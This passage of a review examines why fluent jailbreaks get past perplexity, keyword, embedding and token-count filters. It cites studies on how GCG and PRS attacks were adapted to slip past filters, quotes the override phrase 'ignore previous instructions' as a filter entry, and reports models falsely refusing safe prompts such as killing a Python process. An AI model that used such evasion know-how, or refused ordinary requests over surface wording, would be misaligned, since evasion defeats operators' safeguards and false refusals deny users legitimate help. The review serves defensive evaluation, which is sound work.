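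Alon and Kamfonas noticed that the harmless prompts with extreme scores were mostly short, whereas a GCG prompt has to be long enough to hold a request and a suffix. They therefore trained a classifier on the prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. The classifier, LightGBM, builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It can learn that a perplexity of 3,000 is suspicious in a 40-token prompt but not in a 3-token prompt.

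They compared it with bare thresholds using **F2**, a relative of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

One missed attack lowers F2 as much as four false alarms. The hypothetical detector in the first section has an F1 of 0.70 and an F2 of 0.75.

| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
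| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The best threshold for perplexity alone was 997, so the second row shows roughly the best result this method can achieve on this data. The error figures below are rough estimates worked out from the scores. At a threshold of 400, the filter caught almost every GCG prompt but flagged about 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 1,000 removed most of these false alarms but let some GCG prompts through. The classifier avoided most of this trade-off, with at most about 20 false alarms among about 26,000 harmless test prompts.

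In the test set, the classifier caught 355 machine-made attacks but none of the 23 written by people. The overall score hides this failure, which is the result that matters most for fluent jailbreaks. (The results table also lists four missed machine-made attacks, although the text attributes every miss to the human-written group.) On a chart of perplexity against length, the human-written prompts fall among the harmless ones, so adding length did not help the classifier tell them apart.

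The F2 score of 94.2 per cent is high only because the test set contained so few human-written attacks. If half the attacks had been human-written and the classifier had still caught none of those, F2 would have been about 55 per cent.

Twenty-three prompts is a small sample, and the classifier was trained on few prompts of this kind. The study also used GCG's default settings, which are not designed to keep perplexity low. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledged that an attacker who adjusted GCG to lower perplexity would probably succeed.

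### Windowed perplexity

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a plain perplexity filter and a windowed one. The windowed filter splits the prompt into short stretches, computes the perplexity of each and blocks the prompt if any of these values exceeds the threshold.

Measuring perplexity in windows keeps a long stretch of ordinary text from hiding a high-perplexity suffix. Suppose 100 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 20 come before a 10-token suffix with a perplexity of 3,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 32, which would not look suspicious, but a window covering only the suffix would score 3,000.

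Jain and colleagues used windows of 10 tokens and tested five open chat models of about 7 billion parameters. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. Both filters caught all the unmodified GCG prompts, except that the plain filter let through 1 per cent for one model.

To measure false alarms, they ran both filters on harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test of how well models follow instructions.

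| Model | Harmless prompts flagged, plain | Harmless prompts flagged, windowed |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

With the same prompts and the same rule for setting the threshold, the windowed filter's false-positive rate ranged from 2.5 to 16.2 per cent depending on the model, so the choice of model affects how usable a filter is. Windowing raised the average false-positive rate, probably because a single unusual name or line of code can push one window over the threshold even when the rest of the prompt is plain.

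Jain and colleagues concluded that blocking about one harmless prompt in ten would be untenable. They suggested sending flagged prompts to a further defence, such as paraphrasing, so that a user whose harmless prompt was flagged would get a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

### Attackers who optimise against the filter

Jain and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker by making the optimisation program search for suffixes that worked on the model and had low perplexity. The resulting prompts almost always passed the plain filter, but only about 20 per cent passed the windowed one, ranging from 17 to 32 per cent depending on the length of the suffix. A window of 10 tokens gave the best detection on average across the suffix lengths they tried.

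As GCG gave more weight to low perplexity in order to pass the filter, its suffixes became less effective, until the prompts succeeded less often than the same harmful requests with no suffix. Jain and colleagues saw this as a weakness of the text optimisers of 2023 and warned that it might not last.

By 2025, an adapted GCG had regained most of its success against the filter of Boreiko and colleagues. But that filter was much more lenient than those of Jain and colleagues, so the two results are not directly comparable. A stricter filter is harder to evade, but a public chat service could hardly run one that blocks 9 per cent of ordinary requests.

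### Results since 2023

Windowed perplexity filters still work at a much lower false-positive rate against suffixes that nobody has adapted to evade them. In *LatentBreak* (2025), a threshold that flagged 0.5 per cent of harmless prompts reduced the success of several suffix-optimising attacks to nearly zero. These included AutoDAN, which perplexity filters largely failed to stop in other studies. Text that reads well overall may still contain a few unlikely tokens, which a windowed filter can detect. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's related detector accumulates evidence along the prompt instead of scoring separate windows.

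Filters that average over the whole prompt have done much worse. Wang and colleagues tested one against nine types of attack in their 2025 survey of guardrails. They measured perplexity with Llama-2-7B and set the threshold at the highest value in a set of plain harmful requests. The filter let through every prompt from eight of the nine types, including 1,000 jailbreaks that people had written and shared online, so the earlier result of 0 out of 23 was not due to the small sample. Attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 23.7 per cent of the time on average without the filter and 23.9 per cent with it.

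GCG prompts were the only type the filter caught at all, and its success depended on the target model. It let through 4 per cent of the GCG prompts made for Vicuna-13B but 62 per cent of those made for Llama-3-8B. Wang and colleagues do not explain the gap. It may arise because Vicuna-13B is built on Llama-2 and splits text into the same tokens as the reference model, whereas Llama-3 uses a different set. A suffix made of improbable Llama-3 tokens may break into smaller pieces under Llama-2, and some of these would be easy to predict from the piece before, which would lower the suffix's average perplexity.

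The eight types that passed included 315 prompts in Bengali, which is surprising because Alon and Kamfonas found that prompts in other languages could score high. The way the reference model splits the text may again be the reason, since a script that breaks into many small, predictable pieces can have a low average perplexity.

This filter had the lowest false-positive rate of the 13 guardrail configurations in the comparison. The test used harmless prompts that sound harmful, and a filter that ignores the topic won't flag them for that. But a filter that seldom flags anything also raises few false alarms, so the low rate means little without better recall.

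Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, report the same filter results for the six attack types that they also tested on Llama-3-8B. They followed the earlier benchmark's set-up, so this is probably not independent confirmation. They attribute the poor results to thresholds calibrated with outside data. This could explain the missed GCG prompts, which a lower threshold might have caught, but it explains the missed fluent attacks less convincingly, because their scores overlap with ordinary prompts' scores. In their tests, the filter added 0.2 seconds per prompt and used about 21 gigabytes of GPU memory. Using the chat model itself as the reference model, as Jain and colleagues did, avoids loading a second large model.

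*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a similar split between garbled and readable text in another kind of attack, in which the attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that the model retrieves while working for someone else. On an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a perplexity filter with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent detected 75 per cent of the hidden instructions that ended in random tokens, but none of those that a language model had written and refined in natural language.

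Even catching 75 per cent of attack texts may not stop an attacker who can make several attempts, because they need only one text that passes the filter and can then reuse it. In a later test on Gemini 2.0, with the filter again set to 1 per cent, the best random-token attack still succeeded 98 per cent of the time. That figure counts only the attacker's most successful text, whereas the 75 per cent is a share of all the texts tried.

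The August 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues attributes the filter's failure to flag semantic jailbreaks to its deployment rather than its design. The developers of the original filter had warned that it would miss prompts written by people, and it still works on the garbled text they designed it to catch.

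## Why does no perplexity threshold separate fluent attacks from ordinary prompts?

The perplexity scores of fluent jailbreaks and ordinary prompts overlap heavily, so no threshold separates the two groups. Moving the threshold changes how many prompts a filter blocks but barely raises the share of blocked prompts that are attacks.

### When attacks and harmless prompts score alike

Perplexity does not measure what a prompt asks for, so a harmful prompt and a harmless one can score almost the same. Suppose lemonade is the only forbidden topic. A request for a novel chapter that includes a family's lemonade recipe is then harmful, while the same request about soup is harmless, and the two prompts may differ by a single ordinary word. In a 100-token prompt, replacing one token with another that is ten times less likely multiplies perplexity by 10^(1/100), an increase of about 2.3 per cent,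 if the other tokens stay equally predictable. Perplexity varies far more than that among harmless prompts.

Now suppose that a set of attacks has the same distribution of scores as harmless prompts. For any threshold *t*,

recall = share of attacks scoring above *t*

false-positive rate = share of harmless prompts scoring above *t*

and the two shares are equal wherever *t* is. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of harmless prompts catches 1 per cent of attacks, and one that catches half the attacks also blocks half the harmless prompts. The AUROC is 0.5. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, one alarm in 1,000 is correct, which is no better than picking prompts at random. Blocking a middle band of scores doesn't help either, because every band contains the same share of both groups.

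Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts with the same perplexities as fluent attacks, and whole-prompt perplexity then had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51 on six models, which is close to chance. Because they matched the scores on purpose, this result doesn't show how closely scores match in real traffic. Two other studies give better evidence on real prompts. The human-written jailbreaks in Alon and Kamfonas's study scored about the same as ordinary text, and the filter in Pratap and colleagues' audit flagged no semantic jailbreaks.

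Attacks can also be more predictable than harmless text, and then a filter that flags high perplexity does worse than chance. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured this for documents that an attacker plants in a collection searched by a model, rather than for chat prompts. In a collection of financial texts, the planted documents had an average perplexity of 11.4 and the genuine ones 20.1. The AUROC was 0.197, so a planted document scored higher than a genuine one only about one time in five. In two general-knowledge collections, the AUROC was 0.548 and 0.760, so how detectable the attack was depended heavily on the genuine text in the collection.

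Flagging low scores instead of high ones would turn 0.197 into 0.803. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* rejects this because it would penalise the most reliable legitimate passages. In a chat service, the reversed filter would block ordinary prompts because they are clearly written.

*Jailbreak Protection*, a documentation page for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library, describes a check that divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is high. The check therefore tends to flag long, predictable prompts. At the default threshold, it caught 31.19 per cent of a mixed set of jailbreaks and flagged 7.44 per cent of the other prompts. This is better than chance, but if one prompt in 100 were a jailbreak, only about 4 per cent of the flagged prompts would be jailbreaks. Catching three quarters of the jailbreaks would mean flagging more than a quarter of the other prompts.

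Much of this signal probably comes from length. Jailbreaks that people share online are often long. Many of the false alarms that NVIDIA inspected resembled system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a chat model, and these also tend to be long and carefully worded. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier also combined perplexity and length, but it caught none of the human-written jailbreaks.

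Another fast filter might do better than perplexity, but there is a theoretical limit on what fast filters can guarantee. For any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) constructs a source of adversarial prompts and a model that can recover the harmful requests in them. A filter that runs much faster than the model can barely distinguish these prompts from the ordinary ones. The proof assumes the security of time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic problems that take a set amount of computing time to solve. The result rules out a guarantee covering every possible model, but it doesn't show that current chat models have this weakness, because the proof constructs its own model.

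### Averaging hides a short odd stretch

Averaging over the whole prompt can hide even an attack that does contain improbable text. Suppose 180 tokens with a perplexity of 20 come before a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 1,000. The suffix makes up a tenth of the prompt, and the whole prompt has a perplexity of

20^0.9 × 1,000^0.1 ≈ 30

The same suffix has a very different effect after texts of different lengths:

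| Ordinary tokens before the suffix | Perplexity of the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 141 |
| 60 | 53 |
| 180 | 30 |
| 380 | 24 |

A more improbable suffix barely changes this. Boreiko and colleagues measured a median perplexity of 784,487 over 8-token windows in one kind of garbled attack. A 20-token suffix with that perplexity would raise the 200-token prompt's perplexity to only about 58. The suffix would need a perplexity of roughly 2 × 10^18 to bring the whole prompt to 1,000.

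### What windows recover and what they cannot

Windowed perplexity removes most of this dilution. On the matched prompts of Alshaalan and Rodrigues, the best window size for each model raised the AUROC to between 0.77 and 0.91. Windows of 20 tokens did worse than the best shorter ones because they mix more ordinary text with the suffix.

The gain comes with more false alarms, especially on long prompts. If each 10-token window of ordinary text had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, a 50-token prompt would trigger a false alarm 0.5 per cent of the time and a 2,000-token prompt 18 per cent.

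Filters that use windows also still depend on harmless text being more predictable than the attack. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues first chose harmless prompts with perplexities similar to those of fluent attacks, then prompts with perplexities about two and three times as high. The AUROC of a filter with 15-token windows fell from 0.81 to 0.73 and then to 0.67. With the highest-perplexity harmless prompts, the threshold with the best F1 caught every attack but also flagged 99 per cent of the harmless prompts. About half the prompts in that test were attacks, so blocking nearly everything still gave an F1 of about 0.66. A service that handles many multilingual questions or technical documents might have a milder form of this problem.

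Measuring perplexity in windows doesn't help detect a semantic jailbreak written entirely in ordinary language, because even the highest-scoring window is ordinary. The argument about equal distributions applies to window scores just as it does to whole-prompt scores.

### A filter built from a trillion tokens

The most thorough test of a perplexity filter against attackers who know about it is the 2025 study by Boreiko and colleagues. Their reference model is a table of counts rather than a neural network. They took about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, Reddit posts, scientific papers, computer code and other text, and counted how often each token follows each other token. The probability of a token *b* after a token *a* is then

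*P*(*b* after *a*) = count of the pair *ab* ÷ count of *a*

with 1 added to the count of every pair so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. Looking up a count needs no GPU memory, and anyone can check which pairs made a prompt look unusual.

The filter slides an 8-token window along the prompt. Each window contains seven neighbouring pairs, and its perplexity is the geometric mean of 1/*P* over those pairs. The filter blocks the prompt if any window has a perplexity above 38,276. Counting longer sequences, up to six tokens, made the filter less accurate, because ordinary text contains many long sequences that never occur in the counted text.

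The threshold passed 99.9 per cent of 8-token windows from real text left out of the counts, and 99.9 per cent of a separate set of instructions that averaged 30 tokens. The false-positive rate could be higher for longer prompts, since a 400-token prompt contains 393 windows.

This threshold is very lenient. The filter uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that assigned every token equal probability would give any text a perplexity of 32,000, and the text would pass.

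The researchers ran five attacks on ten open models from 2023 and 2024, using 300 harmful requests and a system prompt that told each model to be safe. The strongest attack, PRS, puts fixed text around the request and adds a garbled suffix. The average success rates were:

| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | about 1% | 24% |
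| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

When the attacks were adapted to the filter, it lowered PRS's success rate by only seven percentage points on average. The drop varied by model. The rate fell from 82 to 63 per cent on Llama-2-7B, but only from 97 to 96 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B.

The adapted suffixes still weren't fluent. For PRS on Llama-2-7B, the median perplexity under the pair-count model fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the threshold. The adapted suffixes' median perplexity under Llama-2-7B itself was 56,338, and the published example is a jumble of mostly English words. PRS got past the filter because the threshold was lenient enough to admit text that could still be distinguished from ordinary writing. A stricter threshold can help against this kind of attack, but much less against a prompt that reads naturally throughout.

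Tightening the threshold helped a lot. When the filter passed only 95 per cent of real text, PRS had difficulty succeeding more than 25 per cent of the time on Llama-2-7B. But few chat services could accept blocking one ordinary prompt in twenty. The researchers also tried the adapted prompts on larger models, including GPT-4o, and on most of them success stayed high whichever threshold the prompts had been written to pass.

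On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, the filter also raised the median computation per PRS attack by half, while the success rate fell from 90 to 62 per cent. Adapting the attack to a windowed filter that used Llama-2-7B's own perplexity gave the same 62 per cent but took nearly seven times as much computation as attacking with no filter. Boreiko and colleagues argue that the extra computation gives a false sense of security, since a patient attacker succeeds just as often. That is a fair way to judge a model's robustness, but the extra computation is still a benefit, though probably a small one, to an operator facing many casual attackers. On a processor performing 10^15 operations per second, the attack adapted to the windowed filter would take about four minutes, compared with 34 seconds for an attack with no filter.

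The 99.9 per cent figure applies to mostly English text. When the researchers translated their 300 requests, the filter rejected 0.3 per cent of the English originals but 68.7 per cent of the requests in Finnish, 52.3 per cent in Polish, 37.7 per cent in French and 26.3 per cent in Spanish. It rejected almost none in Russian, Japanese, Korean or Chinese. The researchers call these rates "relatively low", which is hard to accept when the filter blocks more than a quarter of Spanish requests because of their language.

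### Fluent attacks did badly on several models

The same study contains the best argument for making attackers write fluently. PAIR succeeded 2 to 4 per cent of the time against five of the six Llama models and 15 per cent against the sixth. AutoDAN's success rate never exceeded 5 per cent on any of the six, and BEAST's never exceeded 14 per cent. A filter that forced attackers to use these methods instead of PRS would greatly improve safety, even if it detected no fluent prompts.

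But the attacks did much better on weaker models. On Starling-7B, AutoDAN succeeded 69 per cent of the time and PAIR 51 per cent. PAIR's results also depend on the model that writes its prompts, which here was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that is now old. The low figures therefore show what three programs achieved with their tools and computing budgets, not the limit of fluent attacks.

Other results suggest that fluent attacks can succeed more often. Wang and colleagues tested LLM-Fuzzer, which uses a language model to rewrite jailbreak templates, on Llama-3-8B. It succeeded 49 per cent of the time without a filter and 48 per cent with their perplexity filter. Boreiko and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded only 2 per cent of the time on the same model, though the two studies used different requests and judges. Karne's softened requests also worked often on Gemma-4-31B, a much newer model.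 If natural wording works this often, forcing attackers to write naturally constrains them much less.

### Is a cheap filter still worth running?

A lenient perplexity filter is probably worth running on an English-language service that can compute perplexity with little overhead, but it should not replace a filter that classifies prompts by meaning.

NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* recommends perplexity checks as a fast, inexpensive alternative to having a language model examine every prompt. One check scores the beginning and end of each prompt with GPT-2 Large and blocks the prompt if either has a perplexity above 1,845.65. On average, NVIDIA's checks took 115 to 157 milliseconds on a GPU, but two to three seconds on a CPU.

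NVIDIA reports that this threshold catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts and flags 0.04 per cent of harmless ones. The threshold was certain to catch 49 because NVIDIA set it at the second-lowest score among those same 50 prompts, so the false-positive rate is more informative. At that rate, a service would get 400 false alarms per million harmless prompts, which many services could tolerate, especially if they send flagged prompts for a further check instead of rejecting them.

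The benefit of a perplexity filter depends on how many attackers use garbled text. The filter cut the success rate of unadapted PRS prompts from 89 per cent to zero, so it would stop people who simply copy such prompts. But the criminals in Cisco Talos' logs mostly made plain claims of permission, which contain no garbled text for the filter to detect.

A good guard model may also make the perplexity filter redundant. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the guard models Prompt Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner let through 8, 2 and 0 per cent of the GCG prompts aimed at Llama-3-8B, while the perplexity filter let through 62 per cent. But attackers can optimise a suffix against a guard model, as was done for some of the GCG prompts used by Alshaalan and Rodrigues. A perplexity filter might still catch those prompts, because it measures something different from the guard model.

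A low false-positive rate and a short delay can make a weak filter look better than it is. Wang and colleagues ranked 13 guardrail configurations by the average of five measures: attack success, share of attacks let through, delay, memory use and false alarms. The perplexity filter came ninth with about 0.62, ahead of the version of GuardReasoner that reduced attack success the most. Using no guardrail would score higher by the same formula, at roughly 0.67, because it adds no delay, memory use or false alarms.

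Operators should be most careful about using perplexity to decide which prompts a guard model examines. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this by sending only high-perplexity prompts to the guard. Their test set had 17,297 prompts, about 4 per cent of them attacks. Whole-prompt perplexity saved 8 calls to the first version of Llama Guard, while windowed perplexity saved 18 per cent of calls. They had chosen harmless prompts with unusually high perplexity, so the savings might be larger in ordinary traffic. But any prompt below the threshold skips the guard, and fluent jailbreaks are the attacks most likely to score that low.

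## Why do keyword and pattern filters miss them?

Keyword and pattern filters look for wording that has appeared in attacks or that often accompanies harmful requests. An attacker can usually avoid that wording by stating the same aim in other ordinary words. More elaborate filters of this kind measure other surface properties, such as how many tokens a text uses or how professional it sounds, but fluent jailbreaks can look normal on those measures too.

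### Blocked words and known phrases

The simplest filter checks whether a prompt contains a word from a list. A *regular expression* describes a pattern, so one entry can match many variants of a phrase. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes both techniques and gives "jailbreak" and "ignore previous instructions" as typical entries.

Keyword and pattern filters remain popular because they need little computing. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) used 3,963 known phrases to search 1.2 billion web pages for prompt injections, instructions planted in text that a model will process. Perplexity and machine-learning detectors would have needed too much computing at that scale. Keyword lists also appear in official guidance. China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration issued *Basic Safety Requirements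 for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in April 2025. According to Tech Jack Solutions, this recommended standard specifies a library of at least 10,000 keywords.

Word lists flag harmless prompts and miss forbidden ones that use other words. A list that contains "kill" flags "How do I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program. If lemonade is the forbidden topic, a list that contains "lemonade" misses a question about what people stir into cold water with citrus juice. Adding "citrus" would catch that question but also block questions about marmalade.

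Attackers use neutral wording, as in Karne's indirect requests and the neutral verbs in Cisco Talos' logs. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that public safety datasets, unlike real attackers, overuse words with obvious negative connotations and state malicious aims outright. A keyword filter will therefore probably score better on these datasets than in actual use.

Patterns for known attack phrases raise few false alarms but catch few attacks. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) tested 75 hand-written patterns on prompt injections. Of the texts that matched a pattern, 99.2 per cent were attacks, but the patterns caught only 14.1 per cent of attacks.

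Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, planted instructions in legal contracts that an AI system was supposed to review. Five regular expressions caught 22.2 per cent of them, which corresponds to two of the nine instruction templates. The expressions also flagged 0.29 per cent of one collection of unmodified contracts and none of another. None of the 11 trained detectors beat them on both recall and false alarms. However, the researchers wrote both the expressions and the planted instructions, which may have inflated the expressions' results.

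Keyword and pattern filters could easily have lower recall on semantic jailbreaks than on prompt injections. Prompt injections often contain a command to disregard earlier instructions, which a pattern can match, but a jailbreak phrased as a request for a chapter about a lemonade stall contains no such command.

### False alarms on harmless look-alikes

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the standard test for false refusals, contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones, including the question about the Python process. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as replacing the process with a person. Because "kill" appears in both versions, a filter that looks only for that word must flag both or neither.

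Röttger and colleagues tested chat models rather than filters, but the models made similar mistakes. They labelled the answers by hand:

| Model | Safe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama-2-70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |

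With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of 25 questions that placed a violent or criminal act in a safe context, such as a video game. Without a system prompt, Mistral-7B refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it fully complied with 64 per cent of the unsafe ones.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to *lexical overfitting*, meaning that the models learned in safety training to react to certain words instead of the meaning of the whole prompt. They could not inspect the training data to confirm this. Later experiments show that the form of the training examples affects false refusals. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a version of Llama-2-7B refused the Python question as illegal or harmful. After it was trained to reflect on a request before answering, it explained how to stop the process. In one setting reported in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026),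 a model trained on refusals that gave no reasons complied with only 58 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts. Training on examples that gave the reasons without the refusal statement reduced false refusals.

Newer guard models make this error less often, but some still flag harmless prompts because of the words in them. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing one, two or three words common in prompt injections, with 113 prompts for each number. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several guard models on it. Granite flagged 1.77 per cent of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.62 per cent of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.54 per cent and Llama Guard 4's from zero to 2.65 per cent, while ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) also found that large safety filters wrongly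 flag historical or medical discussions containing words such as "bomb".

### Similarity to past attacks

A filter can also compare each prompt with a store of known attacks. An *embedding model* turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meaning or wording get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two lists **a** and **b** are is

similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (length of **a** × length of **b**)

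The filter blocks a prompt if its similarity to any stored attack exceeds a threshold. This can catch a paraphrase that no pattern matches, but only if the paraphrase is close to a stored attack. Harmless prompts may also be close to one. For example, the lemonade and soup requests that differ by a single word would probably have similar embeddings.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well defences adapt to attacks that an operator has already seen. The study used six attack strategies against three chat models of the time, including GPT-4o. For each strategy, a language model turned a few successful prompts into 1,000 imitations. One defence had a language model write regular expressions that matched these prompts but not a set of harmless ones. Another trained a small classifier on the prompts' embeddings.

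With one observed example per strategy, the regular expressions cut the success of further attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold. They did far better than hand-written patterns did on prompt injections, probably because attacks generated by the same program reuse a lot of wording. On unseen variants of the strategies, the regular expressions and the embedding classifier both lost more of their effectiveness than a guard model trained on the same examples did.

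Most of the variants did not test fluent rewording. The PAIR variant, for example, added misspellings and random characters, and another attack's variant encoded the user's messages. The experiment therefore shows that these filters can stop copies of a known attack, but it provides little evidence about whether they can stop a new fluent version.

Classifiers trained on the wording of past attacks can also miss new types. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) found that known jailbreaks often referred explicitly to company policy or the developer's alignment goals. When the researchers tested classifiers on a type of jailbreak withheld from training, the results suggested that performance would drop for some types, depending on how closely they resembled the others.

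Corll trained a classifier on sequences of three to five characters. It took less than a millisecond to check each prompt, caught 96 per cent of prompt injections and flagged 11 per cent of ordinary harmless prompts. But it could not reliably distinguish using an attack phrase from mentioning one, and it flagged 51.9 per cent of a set of harmless security documents, many of which quoted or discussed attacks.

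Corll's classifier also flagged only about 21 per cent of a set of openly harmful requests. Corll sets this result aside because the requests were not prompt injections, which the classifier was meant to catch. But the result suggests that such a classifier could also miss fluent jailbreaks, since harmful requests without the expected attack wording mostly got through.

### Counting characters per token

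Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, give common strings their own token. An ordinary English word often takes one token, while the same word in cipher breaks into several short pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, built a filter on this difference. It calculates

characters per token = number of characters ÷ number of tokens

and flags a prompt if the result is too low. In their example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifts each letter three places in the alphabet, the passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92.

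Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each in five ways: a letter-shift cipher, reversed text, Base64, binary code and a spelling that replaces letters with similar-looking digits. Their filter, which measures the number of characters per token, distinguished encoded prompts from ordinary ones with 99.7 to 99.9 per cent accuracy across four current tokenizers. It adds almost no computation, because chat services already tokenize every prompt. It also works on stretches of about three tokens, so a sliding window can find an encoded passage within normal text. Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token, so the researchers propose adding GPT-2's tokenizer to recognise such scripts.

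These results measure how well the filter detects encoded text, whether or not the text is harmful. Flagging an encoded version of a harmless prompt counted as a correct detection, and the test did not include fluent jailbreaks as a category to detect. Fluent jailbreaks lack the encoding that the filter detects. For example, "Write a chapter of a novel about a family with a lemonade stall." has 64 characters. If each word and the full stop take one token, the prompt has 14 tokens and averages 4.6 characters per token, well above the threshold, so the filter would not flag it. As with perplexity, checking the text in short windows would not help.

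The filter may even miss some garbled suffixes. GCG picks whole tokens from the model's vocabulary, and many of these are several characters long.

### Scoring tone and relevance

In *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tried to detect jailbreaks from a few qualities of the user's language on 2-Sigma, a platform where medical students practise by talking to simulated patients. They defined jailbreaks much more broadly than usual, including unprofessional, irrelevant or distracting messages as well as unsafe ones.

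The data came from 158 conversations containing 2,302 prompts. Six people rated each prompt on professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and how far it distracted from the task. The researchers trained a small language model to predict each rating, then used the four predictions as input to a classifier that labelled the prompt as a jailbreak or not. They compared seven types of classifier and held back 11 conversations, with 281 prompts, for the final test.

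The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It reached an F1 of 0.78, with 82 per cent recall and 75 per cent precision. Those scores imply that it caught 50 of 61 jailbreaks and flagged 17 of the 220 other prompts, a false-positive rate of nearly 8 per cent. When human ratings replaced the predicted ones, the best F1 was 0.87, so some of the mistakes came from errors in predicting the ratings.

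Many of the remaining errors came from what the four ratings leave out. The classifiers missed students who politely asked the simulated patient for the answer, because these messages were professional and medically relevant. They also missed "Listen to his forehead", which sounds like a clinical instruction but makes no medical sense. They wrongly flagged "Good for you" because it had little medical content.

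The method could also work for other services with one narrow purpose. A bank's customer-service assistant could treat a request for a novel chapter as suspicious because it has nothing to do with banking. A general chat service could not use this test, because fiction, chemistry and computer security are all legitimate topics there. Checking for professional language would not help much either, because attackers can write professionally. Of the four ratings, ethical behaviour is the closest to what a general jailbreak detector needs, but the language models predicted it least well, and even the best model explained only about half the variation in the human ratings.

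### How keyword scoring inflates attack success

Researchers also use keyword lists to decide whether an attack succeeded. The scorer searches the model's answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. It doesn't check whether the answer helps with the harmful request.

The scorer can mistake an answer for a refusal, and it can miss refusals with unfamiliar wording. Röttger and colleagues found that it counted GPT-4's answer to a question about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began with condolences. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, it detected no refusal in 33 per cent of answers from Mistral-7B with a safety system prompt. Human annotators found full compliance in only 3.5 per cent and partial refusal in another 9 per cent.

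Souly, Lu and colleagues measured the effect on jailbreak research in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). They collected 1,361 answers from four models, using 17 jailbreak methods, and had five people rate how fully each answer met the harmful request. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword scores were on average 0.484 higher than the human ratings. Keyword scoring also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was −0.394, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

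Their alternative, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is either 0 or 1, and the other two ratings are rescaled from 0 to 1. A vague answer therefore scores low even if it contains no refusal. This judge's scores were on average only 0.012 too high, and their rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.846. The researchers also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, which helps explain why so many answers that avoided refusal were useless.

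The problem persists in newer comparisons. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. They scored the results with keywords and with Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions. Averaged over the three models, the success rates were:

| Attack | Keyword scoring | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|
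| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 26.7% |
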